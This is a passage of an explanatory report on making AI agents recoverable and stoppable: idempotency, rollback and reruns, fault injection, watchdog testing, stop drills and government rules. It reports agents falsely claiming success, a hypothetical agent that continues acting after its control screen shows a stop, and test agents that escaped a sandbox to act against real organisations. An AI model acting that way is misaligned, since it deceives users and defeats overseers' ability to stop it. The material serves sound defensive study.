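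A better method is to tie the key to the purpose of the action, such as "hotel for trip 17". The harness saves the exact request with this key before sending it, and resends the saved copy after a timeout without consulting the model. If the model later writes a different request for the same purpose, the harness sends it with the original key. Some services, including the payment company Stripe, return an error when a key is reused with different request details, which prevents a second charge.

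Idempotency keys prevent duplicate changes only if the service uses them. *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 12 tasks in which a change succeeded but the confirmation was lost. Simple retries duplicated the change in 53% of runs. Attaching keys lowered this only to 45% because just three of the twelve services used them, though those three produced no duplicates. The main test used small Llama models. A stronger agent might have checked whether the change had succeeded before retrying, but it could not have made the other services use the keys. Keys on individual calls also failed to protect tasks in which a fault occurred partway through a change with several parts.

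### Finding out what happened

An idempotency key can prevent a second booking without showing whether the first one exists. To study this difference, Xu built a harness with several safeguards and removed some of them in turn (*Idempotency Is Not Recovery*, preprint, November 2026).

The full version first checks that the agent has permission to take an action and records the action in a ledger that survives a crash. It then sends the action with a key. When the reply arrives, it saves evidence of the result and marks the action as complete. If the harness crashes, it restarts by finding unfinished entries in the ledger and querying the target system for the outcome of each one, a step Xu calls reconciliation. If the target system can't establish what happened, the action stays marked as unresolved.

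Xu collected 96 model responses to 24 constructed cases, such as adding an alert or updating a support ticket. Each version of the harness then replayed the same responses while Xu injected ten kinds of fault, including crashes, lost replies and failures to save evidence. This produced 7,513 trials on Windows and the same number on Linux. A separate record in the target system showed which actions had taken effect.

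Even without reconciliation, the harness never repeated an action in the 200 crash and replay trials where Xu could establish the outcome. But in all 100 trials where it crashed just after the action took effect, it could not determine whether the action had happened, while the full version with reconciliation could determine this every time.

When Xu removed the ledger along with some related safeguards, the harness recovered in only 200 of 300 trials, compared with 300 of 300 for the full version. In all 170 relevant trials, the target system had carried out an action for which the harness had no final record. Xu removed four capabilities together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference.

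These safeguards are slow. On Linux, the full version handled 42 actions per second and the simplest version 319. This speed may not matter to an agent that waits several seconds for its model before each action, but it could limit a harness that serves many agents. The full version also does not mark an action as complete without saved evidence, so faults in saving the evidence left 75 of 100 actions unresolved.

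The perfect scores come from favourable conditions. Xu's target system honoured every key and could return records of past actions, which many real services can't do. The thousands of trials also reuse the same 24 cases, so they are not independent tests.

### When rollback repeats the mistake

Even if a run's outside effects have been dealt with, the agent may make the same mistake again. In a study by Wang and colleagues, an annotator judged that restoring the agent's state to just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed runs (37%). In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. In the remaining four, the error had already spread to state that the agents shared.

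Nobody reran the agents to test these judgements. None of the runs changed a shared or outside system, so the 37% figure is probably too optimistic for agents that make bookings and payments.

A rerun therefore usually needs some new information. Dubey tested how much in an August 2026 preprint. The deterministic checks described earlier, which recalculate totals and look for missing calls, had flagged wrong answers in a set of 120 runs. Dubey took 55 runs that were actually wrong, rolled each back to the last step where the agent gathered facts, and let the model redo everything after it. Each result is an average over three repeats.

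| What the agent received after the rollback | Wrong runs corrected | *p*-value against a plain rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 16% | |
| The name of the check that failed | 45% | 0.0005 |
| The check's finding, with values | 36% | 0.019 |
| A general instruction to check again | 36% | 0.035 |
| An instruction to use the calculator | 28% | 0.17 |
| A policy that Dubey calls "adaptive" | 21% | 0.61 |

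A language model can give a different answer to the same prompt, so a plain rerun fixes some failed runs by chance, in this case about one in six. Telling the model which check had failed nearly tripled that rate. Over all 120 runs, this raised the success rate from 52% to 73% and took about one extra model call per run. It broke no correct runs, because the checks had not flagged any.

Only this result remains statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the extra information had no effect. With five independent comparisons, the chance that at least one falls below 0.05 by luck is 1 − 0.95<sup>5</sup> ≈ 23%. Dubey therefore used the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, giving a threshold of 0.01. The *p*-values for the general instruction and the detailed finding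 are both above that threshold.

Agents made fewer corrections with the detailed finding, which contained the correct total in 26 of the 55 cases, than with only the name of the check. The difference is small and could be due to chance, so it doesn't show that including the values did harm. The result does suggest that the agents could usually find the right total once they knew where to look.

In a separate test, Dubey injected five kinds of fault into 25 live runs and had the harness attempt a repair after each alarm from the telemetry monitor. Rerunning fixed four of the five runs in which the agent's goal had changed, but no other kind of failure. Broken tools returned the same broken results the second time. The intervention still saved money on loops by ending them after 10 steps instead of 30.

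Dubey's tasks mostly involved looking up facts and calculating totals, so a rollback had no payments to reverse. The method also depends on a check that can identify the error. If the hotel tool reports a false but believable price, the totals will still agree and no check will fail.

### Correcting an agent while it works

An agent may follow advice at the start of a rerun but stop following it later. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTether*, tracked 173 reruns that each began with a diagnosis of the previous failure. Only 71% of the agents had obeyed every instruction up to the fifth tool call, and fewer than half had done so up to the thirteenth.

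AgentTether, presented in July 2026, repairs a failed run in two stages. It builds a graph showing which earlier results each step used. Two anomaly detectors mark suspicious parts of the graph, and a language model reads those parts and writes a diagnosis with instructions for the next attempt. The system also records which problems the agent has fixed, to keep later attempts from reintroducing them.

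During the next attempt, AgentTether checks the agent's behaviour after each tool call and before accepting a text reply. It looks for repeated calls with identical arguments, corrections the agent has not yet made, and unexpected destructive actions. It also computes a drift score, which is higher when the agent's current action is less closely related in meaning to its task and instructions.

The drift threshold depends on how much harm the action could do. It is 0.35 for destructive actions, 0.55 for gathering information and 0.50 for everything else. AgentTether also averages recent scores, with a weight of 0.3 on the newest one, so that one odd step doesn't trigger a correction. Suppose the average is 0.2 and the next action scores 0.8. The new average is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38. This is below the threshold for a web search, so AgentTether would do nothing, but above the threshold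 for closing a bank account, so a second model would check whether the agent has drifted.

When AgentTether intervenes, it usually adds a short correction to the tool's result, which the agent reads before choosing its next action. It can also stop a text reply and insert a message that appears to come from the user. It limits how often it does either. After the agent takes an expected action that changes data, AgentTether steps in only to break loops. It stops intervening once the agent has made all the expected corrections.

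Zhao and colleagues tested the system on τ-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. Its banking tasks were the hardest. The agent, built on Qwen3.7-max, failed 83 of the 97 on its first attempt. Each method then had up to three more attempts.

| Method | Failed banking tasks repaired |
|---|---|
| Rerun without new information | 22 of 83 (27%) |
| Rerun with the evaluator's verdict on the last attempt | 17 of 83 (20%) |
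| Rerun with the agent's own reflections | 22 of 83 (27%) |
| AgentTether's diagnosis only | 39 of 83 (47%) |
| AgentTether's diagnosis and corrections during the run | 49 of 83 (59%) |

With an agent built on GPT-5.4, the complete system repaired 56 of 86 failed tasks (65%). Most of that gain came from the diagnosis, since corrections during the run added only about 5 percentage points.

Corrections can also make a run fail. Qwen3.7-max solved 13 banking tasks only with corrections during the run, but three only without them. Those three averaged 29 interventions each, compared with 11 for the tasks that benefited. Zhao and colleagues found that repeated warnings about a necessary action could make the agent plan again instead of carrying it out. On the simpler retail and airline tasks, corrections during the run made no clear difference.

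These repair rates would be hard to match in a real bank. The benchmark's evaluator identified the failed runs, while a deployed system has to detect them itself. Each attempt at a τ-bench task also starts with a fresh copy of the database. In a real bank, any transfers made or accounts closed in the first attempt would still be in effect when the second began.

### Resuming after a pause

A paused run can go wrong even if the agent made no mistake, because the world changes while the agent waits. OpenAI (2026) described a failure of this kind in conventional software after an outage on 4 March 2026. A circuit breaker had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to OpenAI's models. Other automated systems kept queuing capacity changes based on outdated information. When the breaker was released, all the queued changes ran at once.

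A circuit breaker at OpenAI correctly paused a queue of changes, but the system later resumed without checking the queue. The changes then took many of the engines that run the models out of service at the same time. Requests to several models were slow or failed for about 30 minutes, until engineers reassigned the capacity by hand. OpenAI said it would add safeguards to detect outdated information, prevent large batches from running after a long pause, and make the state of its circuit breakers easier to see.

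The same precautions apply to a paused agent. Suppose a watchdog pauses the Lisbon agent for three hours while five tool calls are waiting, including a hotel payment. In that time the price may rise, a free hold on the flight may expire, or the user may book a room by phone. The harness should discard the waiting calls and read the current bookings and prices into the context before the model chooses its next step. If the price has changed, it should also ask the user for approval again, since they agreed to the old one.

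Wang and colleagues describe REVISE, a system that records which information each result depends on and, when some of that information changes, recomputes only the affected results. For example, if a flight's arrival date changes, the agent has to look for a new hotel booking but can keep the conference registration.

The harness should then gradually restore the agent's ability to act, as a half-open circuit breaker does with its trial call. It can allow one search first, then one reversible action such as a free hold, and confirm with the hotel that the hold exists before allowing a payment. If many agents were paused together, the harness should restart them a few at a time, because resuming them all at once can overload the service whose failure caused the pause.

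## How are faults injected before release, and what do the tests show?

Many safeguards act only when something goes wrong, so a developer may not find out that one is broken until a user needs it. In fault injection, a tester deliberately causes faults before release and records how the agent, its harness and its watchdog respond.

Fault injection comes from dependability testing. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces it from early tools that corrupted processor and memory contents to later ones that disturbed messages between services. Chaos engineering, popularized by Netflix, injects controlled faults into live systems to check that they tolerate realistic failures. An agent can spend money and send emails, so its testers will usually want to use copies of the outside systems rather than the live ones.

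### A test, step by step

Suppose a tester wants to know what the Lisbon agent does when the card tool takes a payment but its reply gets lost. The tester first defines a normal run as one that books the right flight and room, charges the card once for each, and contacts only the airline and the hotel. Agents vary from run to run, so the tester also measures how often runs are normal without a fault.

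The tester then chooses the fault, where it enters, and how long it lasts. In this case, a small program between the harness and the card tool forwards the first payment request and discards the reply. AgentChaos, a fault-injection tool by Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), can apply a fault to one call, every call, the first three calls, or each call with a probability of 30%.

Testers then run matched trials, which keep the task, model, instructions and starting state the same and vary only the fault. Zhou and colleagues also send their fault-free runs through the injector, set to change nothing, so that the injector can't be the cause of any difference. Each task needs several runs with the fault and several without it. For example, *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes a test that flips two bits in one randomly chosen weight of the agent's model. The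 study ran each of 218 tasks 8 to 13 times without the fault and 15 to 25 times with it.

Finally, the tester judges both the outcome and the side effects. Suppose the agent books the right trip in 46 of 50 fault-free runs and in 44 of 50 runs with the lost reply, but the card company's records show that 12 of those 44 users paid twice. Only 32 of the 50 runs with the fault were correct, although the fault would look almost harmless from the booking counts alone. The tester has to read the card company's records directly, because an agent that has charged someone twice often reports success.

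### Where faults can enter

| Place of entry | Example of a fault | What the tester checks |
|---|---|---|
| Model response | The reply breaks off after 30% of its length | Does the harness reject the incomplete reply? |
| Tool | The hotel tool reports a booking that it didn't make | Does anything read the booking back before the user hears about it? |
| Message between agents | A message arrives without some of its required fields | Does the receiving agent ask for the missing fields? |
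| Memory | A saved note contains the wrong arrival date | Does the agent compare the note with the airline's record? |
| Harness | The code that reads the model's output drops a tool call | Does the run end with an error or with a false claim of success? |
| Watchdog | The watchdog crashes or stops receiving telemetry | Does the harness block risky actions? |

Existing tools cover the first three rows best. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) presents a tool that injects faults into model calls, tool calls and messages between agents, but leaves memory and coordination faults to later work. Testers can get ideas for harness faults from real bug reports, such as those Chen, Chen and colleagues studied in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026).

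Faults in a safeguard can be very hard to detect after a run. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tested whether language models could diagnose ten types of injected fault from records of 275 runs. Even the strongest model almost never recognised a bypassed guardrail (a skipped safety check) from the record of that run alone. Testers can compare the faulty run with a matched run in which the guardrail works.

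### Faults in tools and model replies

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2026) tested agents on 20 short tasks, such as booking the cheapest flight between two cities. The main fault setting disrupted about 17.5% of tool calls with a mix of timeouts, rate limits (refusals after too many requests), partial replies, changed formats and outdated data. A program determined success by checking the final state, for example whether the reservation was confirmed and in the right passenger's name.

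The agents recovered from 73 of the 99 explicit errors. A simple agent that alternates reasoning with tool calls recovered from 38 of 47 (81%), and one that also reflects on its failures recovered from 35 of 52 (67%). Gupta concludes that simpler agents cope better with faults. The results are consistent with this, but a gap this large could occur by chance about 12% of the time, even if the errors were independent.

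Gupta also tested some types of fault separately, with 80 runs each. Agents succeeded in 79 runs with timeouts, 78 with partial replies and 75 with rate limits. The four-run difference between timeouts and rate limits is too small to establish that rate limits do the most harm. The models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, are also several generations old.

Random fault injection leaves some runs without a fault, so a success rate over all runs makes the agents look more robust than they are. Gupta's scheduling tasks took 2.1 tool calls on average. If each call has a 17.5% chance of a fault, a run of that length has only a 1 − 0.825<sup>2.1</sup> ≈ 33% chance of having one. About two thirds of the scheduling runs with fault injection switched on would therefore have had no faults, as would about a third of the travel runs, which took 5.4 calls.

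AgentChaos injects faults into the model's replies instead of the tools' replies. It intercepts the web traffic between the agent's software and the model provider, so the tester doesn't have to change the agent's code. Of its 65 fault settings, 48 each combine one of six fault types with one of two targets (the reply's text or its tool calls) and one of the four schedules. The other 17 combine several faults or place one at a particular point in the run.

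Tan and colleagues tested five agent systems with four models from late 2025. The table shows how many percentage points four of the systems lost on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, averaged over the fault settings.

| System | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Seed-1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MapCoder (a pipeline of specialised agents) | 48.6 | 49.3 | 46.5 | 46.8 |
| MAD (agents that debate) | 24.2 | 18.3 | 17.7 | 19.1 |
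| AutoGen (one agent writes code, another runs it) | 19.4 | 21.4 | 15.4 | 20.0 |
| EvoMAC (agents that revise their work repeatedly) | 18.5 | 23.5 | 19.9 | 20.6 |

In these figures, the ranking of the systems varies by model, although the AgentChaos project page describes it as identical for all four. EvoMAC lost the least with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the second most with the other three models. With every model, MapCoder lost more than twice as much as any other system in the table. In a pipeline, each agent builds on the one before, so an early fault affects everything after it.

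The fifth system, a software engineering agent called Mini-SE, lost less than one point. Tan and colleagues tested it only on SWE-bench Pro, a much harder benchmark where agents solve fewer tasks to begin with, so their scores have less room to fall.

Truncated replies did the most damage, more than obvious faults such as server errors. Agents usually retried after a server error, but often accepted a truncated reply as complete. Automatic methods for diagnosing faults identified truncation correctly only 4.3% of the time. *AgentCheck* (2026), which injects faults into tool results, shows a similar pattern. Its five agent set-ups passed 184 of 200 tests in which a tool failed to run properly, but only 95 of 200 in which the tool returned bad data.

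### Faults in messages between agents

Zhou and colleagues' October 2026 study is the largest of these experiments. It used 100 web, office and programming tasks and three open-weight models: DeepSeek V4 Flash, Qwen3.8-27B and Qwen3.5-9B. In the main experiment, each faulted run was meant to receive one fault, such as a lost, late, outdated or incomplete message. The fault reached its target in 15,882 of 16,200 runs, and Zhou and colleagues excluded the rest from their analysis.

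Of the 15,882 runs, 80.2% failed. Some would have failed even without a fault, so the researchers got a better estimate of the damage by counting only faulted runs whose fault-free counterpart had succeeded. They compared three ways of connecting the agents.

| Arrangement | How the worker's evidence reaches the final decision | Failures caused by the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential | Through a verifier | About 97% |
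| Hierarchical | Through a supervisor, which also makes the decision | About 97% |
| Flat | Through a verifier and also directly | 37% to 62%, depending on the model |

The Flat arrangement did better because its direct route carried a second copy of the evidence, which the injector had left intact. When the message with the evidence was lost, Flat's success rate was about 66 percentage points higher than the other two arrangements'. When the fault occurred before the worker had produced the evidence, the difference was under one percentage point. Corrupting every route removed the advantage, and none of the 18 runs in that test succeeded.

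The size of the overall advantage therefore depends on where the tester puts the faults. Five of the six faults in the main experiment affected the handover of evidence, which is where a second route helps. With more faults at earlier stages, Flat's advantage would have been smaller.

Losing a tool result did less harm when the agent had another chance to get the information. In 110 runs on website administration tasks, the injector discarded a tool result while the agent was still exploring the site. The agent later received another table of data in 82 of these runs, and 74 of those 82 succeeded. All 28 runs without a later table failed.

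About a fifth of the failures for which Zhou and colleagues had complete records gave no immediate sign of trouble. Among failures involving incomplete messages, the share was 76%. Some of these failures are less serious than they sound, because a run could need the right supporting evidence as well as the right answer to pass. One run gave the correct answer but failed because the verifier had accepted a message with three required fields missing.

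The researchers also tested two kinds of protection on 106 failures. Resending lost messages and discarding duplicates fixed 72 of them. Checking the evidence and fetching it again fixed the other 34. Neither protection fixed any of the failures that the other did, so a harness needs both.

### When does a failed test count against the agent?

Testers can't learn how an agent handles a fault that never reaches it. If the fault does reach the agent and the run fails, they also need to know what the agent could have done differently. To study this problem, He and colleagues built SSCBench, using five current model set-ups, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6.

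They injected a fault into a task only if the same model had already solved that task without one, and they confirmed that the fault took effect in 1,189 of 1,191 runs. They also checked that every test case gave the agent a legitimate way to discover the error before relying on it.

The false report of a successful flight change shows why those precautions aren't enough. DeepSeek-V4-Pro relied on the report in all 30 of its runs and never saw the unchanged reservation. Those runs show that the model doesn't check its changes, but not whether it would ignore contrary evidence. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation first in all 29 of its runs and relied on the false report in only one.

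If an agent doesn't check the record, the harness can read it back for the agent, but if the agent sees the contradiction and carries on, the developer needs a rule that blocks the next action. Across all five models, agents relied on the false report in 101 of 141 runs. In 17 of those 101 runs, the agent had seen the evidence against the report before relying on it, and in 57 it never saw that evidence.

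Another SSCBench fault is a fairer test of how agents treat evidence. It changed the return date of a round trip to a day before the outbound flight. Both dates were in the same tool result, so every agent had the information it needed to spot the contradiction, but the agent used the wrong date in all 149 runs.

Small details of the test can also change the result. In one comparison, He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to look at the reservation again. Agents then looked again in 18 of 115 runs, down from 61, and relied on the false report in all 115, up from 76. A developer should therefore test the agent with the same tool descriptions and messages it will have after release.

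The word "recovery" is also ambiguous. He and colleagues distinguish between preventing an error, withdrawing a false claim, and repairing the damage. In 27 runs, the agent saw the unchanged reservation only after it had relied on the false report, and in 26 of these it no longer stood by the report at the end. Those 26 runs count as withdrawals, but withdrawing the claim doesn't repair the damage if the user has already left for the airport.

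Using a language model to score the runs can also introduce errors. One such judge was given a description of each fault and asked whether the agent had relied on it. The judge was wrong in 16 of the 20 runs it assessed where the agent had not. It seems to have counted the presence of a fault as a failure by the agent. Testers should compare an automatic judge with human labels on runs where the agent handled the fault correctly, as well as on runs without faults.

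### Testing the watchdog

A watchdog needs its own test, with both faulted and healthy runs. The tester measures the share of faulted runs in which the watchdog raises an alarm, the delay between the fault and the alarm, and the share of healthy runs that the watchdog flags. An alarm that comes before the fault is a false alarm, even if the run fails later.

Detection delays can mislead if the tester leaves out the failures that the watchdog missed. Suppose that in 100 faulted runs, the watchdog raises an alarm after 2 steps in 40 runs, after 10 steps in 20 runs, and never in the other 40. The median delay among the runs it caught is 2 steps, but it needs 10 steps to catch at least half of all the faulted runs.

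The healthy runs should include some with slow tools, long waits and unusual but correct methods, since a watchdog is most likely to stop these by mistake. The tester should also hide any sign of the injection. MCP-Injector, for instance, tags each faulted reply with a header, so a watchdog that could read the header would easily detect the fault.

The tester then breaks the watchdog itself by killing its process, cutting off its telemetry, revoking its credentials and blocking its stop orders. If the harness relies on a lease from the watchdog, it should refuse new tool calls once the lease expires.

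Detection and stopping need separate tests. In OpenAI's September incident, the monitor raised its alert but the automatic stop failed, and a test that ended with the alert would have passed.

### Stop drills

In a stop drill, an organisation tells an agent to stop, then checks that it is no longer doing anything and can no longer access any systems. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* calls this a "stand-down drill" and argues that agents must be drilled as a group, because testing them one at a time can miss what they do together.

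Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, suggests giving a test agent several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and a pending message to a supplier, and withdrawing its permission halfway through. For the Lisbon trip, a drill could go like this:

1. Three agents book flights, book hotels and send emails, all with test accounts.
2. The hotel agent starts a subagent, and the email agent schedules a message for ten minutes later.
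3. One agent leaves an instruction for the others on a shared message board.
4. An operator orders the whole group to stop while all of this is pending.
5. The tester tries each agent's credentials from another machine, using a harmless request.
6. The tester waits until after the scheduled email was due, then searches the records of the airline, hotel and mail services for anything that happened after the order.

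The agents pass if none of their credentials still work and no new action appears after the permitted delay. The tester can't rely on the control panel to confirm this. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical logistics system whose main screen confirms a stop while a second agent keeps redirecting shipments through another service. The outside records would show the redirected shipments.

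### What 300 trials without a failure can show

Suppose the tester runs 300 independent trials with a lost payment reply, and the agent never charges anyone twice. The true rate of double charges may still be above zero. If that rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of *p* for which this chance is 5%:

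(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup> = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/300</sup> ≈ 0.0099.

The true rate could therefore be as high as about 1%. A handy approximation for *n* trials without a failure is 3/*n*.

| Independent trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single double charge in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

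The 300 trials are often less informative than they seem. If the tester spreads them evenly over six types of fault, each type gets 50 trials, and the limit for any one type is 5.8%. If the fault reaches the agent in only a third of the runs, as in the scheduling example, only about 100 trials count, and the limit is 3%.

Repeating the same task helps less than adding new ones. Ten runs on each of 30 tasks also make 300, but if an agent either always or never fails on a given task, those runs give no more information than 30 trials, and the limit is 9.5%. Real agents fall between this case and fully independent runs, so the tester should use as many different tasks as possible and report how many there were.

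### Do injected faults resemble natural ones?

The 1% limit applies only to runs that contain this fault. If 2% of real runs lose a payment reply, a 1% failure rate in those runs means one double charge per 5,000 real runs. This calculation works only if the developer knows how common the fault is and the natural fault looks like the injected one.

An injected fault can differ in form from the real fault it imitates. In the example record in the AgentChaos documentation, a server error reaches the agent as text in the model's reply. A real server error would normally reach the harness as an error code and trigger its retry rules, so the injected error tests different code. Injected faults can also differ from one another in how far they spread. *Beyond Fixed Fault Models* (2026), a study of injected bugs in cloud software, notes that a change that stops a service from starting tests something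 different from a small defect that lets it keep running with inconsistent data.

The biggest gap is that most of the tests above disturb something the agent receives, while the failed runs that Wang and colleagues traced most often began with the agent's own bad decision, made with adequate information. A tester can plant a false belief in an agent's notes, but the agent may not behave as it would if it had reached that conclusion itself. Good results on injected faults may therefore not carry over to failures that nobody injected, on which Dubey's monitors did no better than chance.

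Testers can make tests more realistic by basing them on real failures. MCP-Injector injects faults in the proportions developers reported, and OpenAI built new tests from its long-running model's misbehaviour. Both approaches still miss failures that nobody has noticed or reported.

### What can a release criterion claim?

AWS's *Regularly test degraded system performance*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, recommends that developers write down acceptance criteria for each failure scenario. These cover which fallback should start, how much worse the service may become, and how quickly it should recover. For the Lisbon agent, the criteria might be:

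- no double charges in 300 independent trials with a lost payment reply
- an alarm within five steps in all of 29 different looping runs
- no more than 2 alarms in 300 varied healthy runs
- no actions after the permitted delay in any stop drill

The figure of 29 comes from the same kind of calculation. If the watchdog caught only 90% of such loops, it would have a 0.9<sup>29</sup> ≈ 4.7% chance of catching 29 in a row. Passing therefore supports, with 95% confidence, a detection rate of at least 90% for loops like those tested.

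If an agent meets the first criterion, the developer can claim only that, with this model, harness and set of tools, a lost payment reply leads to a double charge less than about 1% of the time. The claim doesn't cover other faults, and it no longer applies once the developer changes the model or rewrites a tool description. AWS advises running fault-injection experiments at least monthly, and its failure-testing guidance recommends blocking any release that handles failures worse than the previous one.

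The same guidance recommends adding failures from real use to the tests every quarter. If most of these failures resemble none of the injected faults, the developer has been testing for the wrong problems, and another 300 successful trials with the same faults won't correct that.

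## What do governments and security agencies ask for?

Developers set release criteria like these for themselves. Governments and security agencies now also want people to be able to stop AI systems, but their requests differ in legal force. The European Union has a binding law, but its relevant duties don't apply yet. In the United States, members of Congress have proposed two "kill switch" bills, neither of which had become law by late October 2026. Security agencies in five countries have published non-binding advice.

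### Binding law: the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act places most of its technical duties on "high-risk" systems. Some are high-risk because of how they are used in areas such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. Others are part of a product that already needs an outside safety assessment, such as some medical devices. The high-risk duties would generally cover an agent that screens job applicants, but they would not cover the Lisbon agent because booking a business trip is not a listed use.

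Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. They must be able to watch for anomalies and malfunctions, override the system's output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state. A way to kill the process isn't enough, because killing the price conversion script partway, for example, would not leave the system in a safe state. The Act requires these abilities only as far as they are appropriate and proportionate, so it doesn't prescribe one design.

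Under Article 14, a person operates the stop, and the article does not require an automatic watchdog. But a fast agent can do a lot before anyone looks at an alert, so its provider may need an automatic stop to make human oversight effective.

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, including those arising from its interaction with people or other systems. False prices returned by a hotel tool would be a fault of this kind. The article lists backup and fail-safe plans as optional ways to achieve robustness. Providers must declare the system's accuracy and how they measured it, but Article 15 sets no minimum.

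Both articles were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and a year later for products. Less than a week before the first date, an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force and postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for products, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Voluntary guidance from six agencies

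Six agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services* on 30 April 2026 (NSA, 2026). The Australian Cyber Security Centre led the work. The guidance is mainly about security, but one of its examples is an ordinary malfunction. A small coordination flaw makes several agents keep replanning and handing unclear subtasks to one another. Their tool calls and messages multiply until the system runs short of resources and parts of it fail. Some agents then invent results, which others accept as true.

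The agencies recommend that agents stop by default and refer the problem to a person when a situation is uncertain. They also recommend that an agent keep offering partial service when some of its functions fail. A developer has to decide which response suits each fault. For example, an agent might offer partial service when the hotel tool is down, but stop when it can't tell whether a payment went through.

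The rule about uncertainty works only if something detects the uncertainty. An agent that treats a false price as correct has no reason to stop, and the models in Zhu and colleagues' tests usually continued even when a task was impossible. It therefore helps that the agencies want the system's designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need a person's approval. Their examples include resetting a system, sending data out of the network and deleting critical records.

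The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners advise sorting an agent's actions by their likely impact and by how easily someone can undo them. They also recommend version control, so that an operator can return to an earlier version of the agent that behaved well. Restoring that version protects future runs but doesn't reverse actions already taken, such as a room the Lisbon agent booked.

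Containment means limiting how much damage a failing agent can do. The agencies recommend separating high-risk agents from other systems, giving each agent only the access its task requires, and preventing agents from changing their own logs. They also want an agent's permissions to be cut automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. This is milder than ending the run and can leave the agent able to read data while it waits for a person.

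Two of the recommendations need care in practice. Having several agents jointly approve a moderate-risk action adds little if they all run on the same model and share its mistakes. Limiting resources to interrupt long-running tasks would also interrupt an agent that is working correctly on a long job.

The agencies say their advice is general because they consider current methods for testing the security of agents immature and sensitive to small changes in wording. Until these methods and standards improve, they advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency.

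### The UK's interim advice on emergency shutdown

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the six agencies, published further advice on 20 August 2026 after several incidents with AI agents. In one of them, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July during a routine test of agents' hacking skills. It had run the test 122 times with several models. In 10 of those runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations on the internet, 19 times in all. According to CIR Magazine's *NCSC* report, the most serious case was an attempt to tamper with an open-source software project. The attempt failed, and investigators found no real-world harm.

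The NCSC advises organisations to be able to halt an agent's autonomous activity immediately. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that this includes cutting the agent's network access and its connection to the model when necessary. The NCSC also advises organisations to watch higher-risk agents in real time and name the people responsible for them. Naming those people addresses a problem from OpenAI's September incident, in which staff had an alert but were unsure whether to stop the run.

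The NCSC also warns against relying only on safeguards built into the model or the agent's framework, because an agent may find weaknesses in them. The NCSC therefore suggests running the agent, its supporting systems and the model separately where possible, which also makes it easier to cut one off from the others.

"Immediately" is hard to test without a starting point. The UK AI Security Institute contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the agents had begun to act before anyone noticed. To turn the advice into a target, an organisation has to set one time limit for noticing a problem and another for stopping the agent afterwards. The NCSC describes its advice as interim and plans to replace it with formal guidance.

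### The House bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create a legal duty to be able to stop the largest AI systems. Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced it as H.R. 9917 on 23 July 2026. The details below come from the sponsor's draft of 13 July.

The bill covers an AI system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than 100 million dollars at market prices. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least 500 million dollars from it in the previous year. It would have to be able to do four things:

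- stop the system from producing output
- end users' access to it
- suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law. It would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) presents the ability to slow a system as a requirement, but the draft bill only requires the department to consider it.

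The department could order a company to act after a "covered incident". This means that a system:

- interfered with a lawful order to shut it down
- hid its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- unintentionally caused at least 10 deaths or 100 million dollars in damage
- pursued a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

The last item is very broad. One of its examples is a system that changes operating rules without authorisation. Read literally, this could include the Lisbon agent raising its own spending limit, if the agent used a covered model. The department's response would have to be proportionate, so it would be unlikely to shut down the whole model over one hotel room. An agent that repeats the same search all night would probably not count, because it is still pursuing the user's goal.

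Incidents during structured testing don't count either. The sponsors say in their announcement that the bill addresses the attack on Hugging Face, but that attack began during a test of hacking skills, so a company could argue that the department had no power to issue an order. The department could answer that the test was no longer structured once the agents had left their sandbox. The draft does not settle the question.

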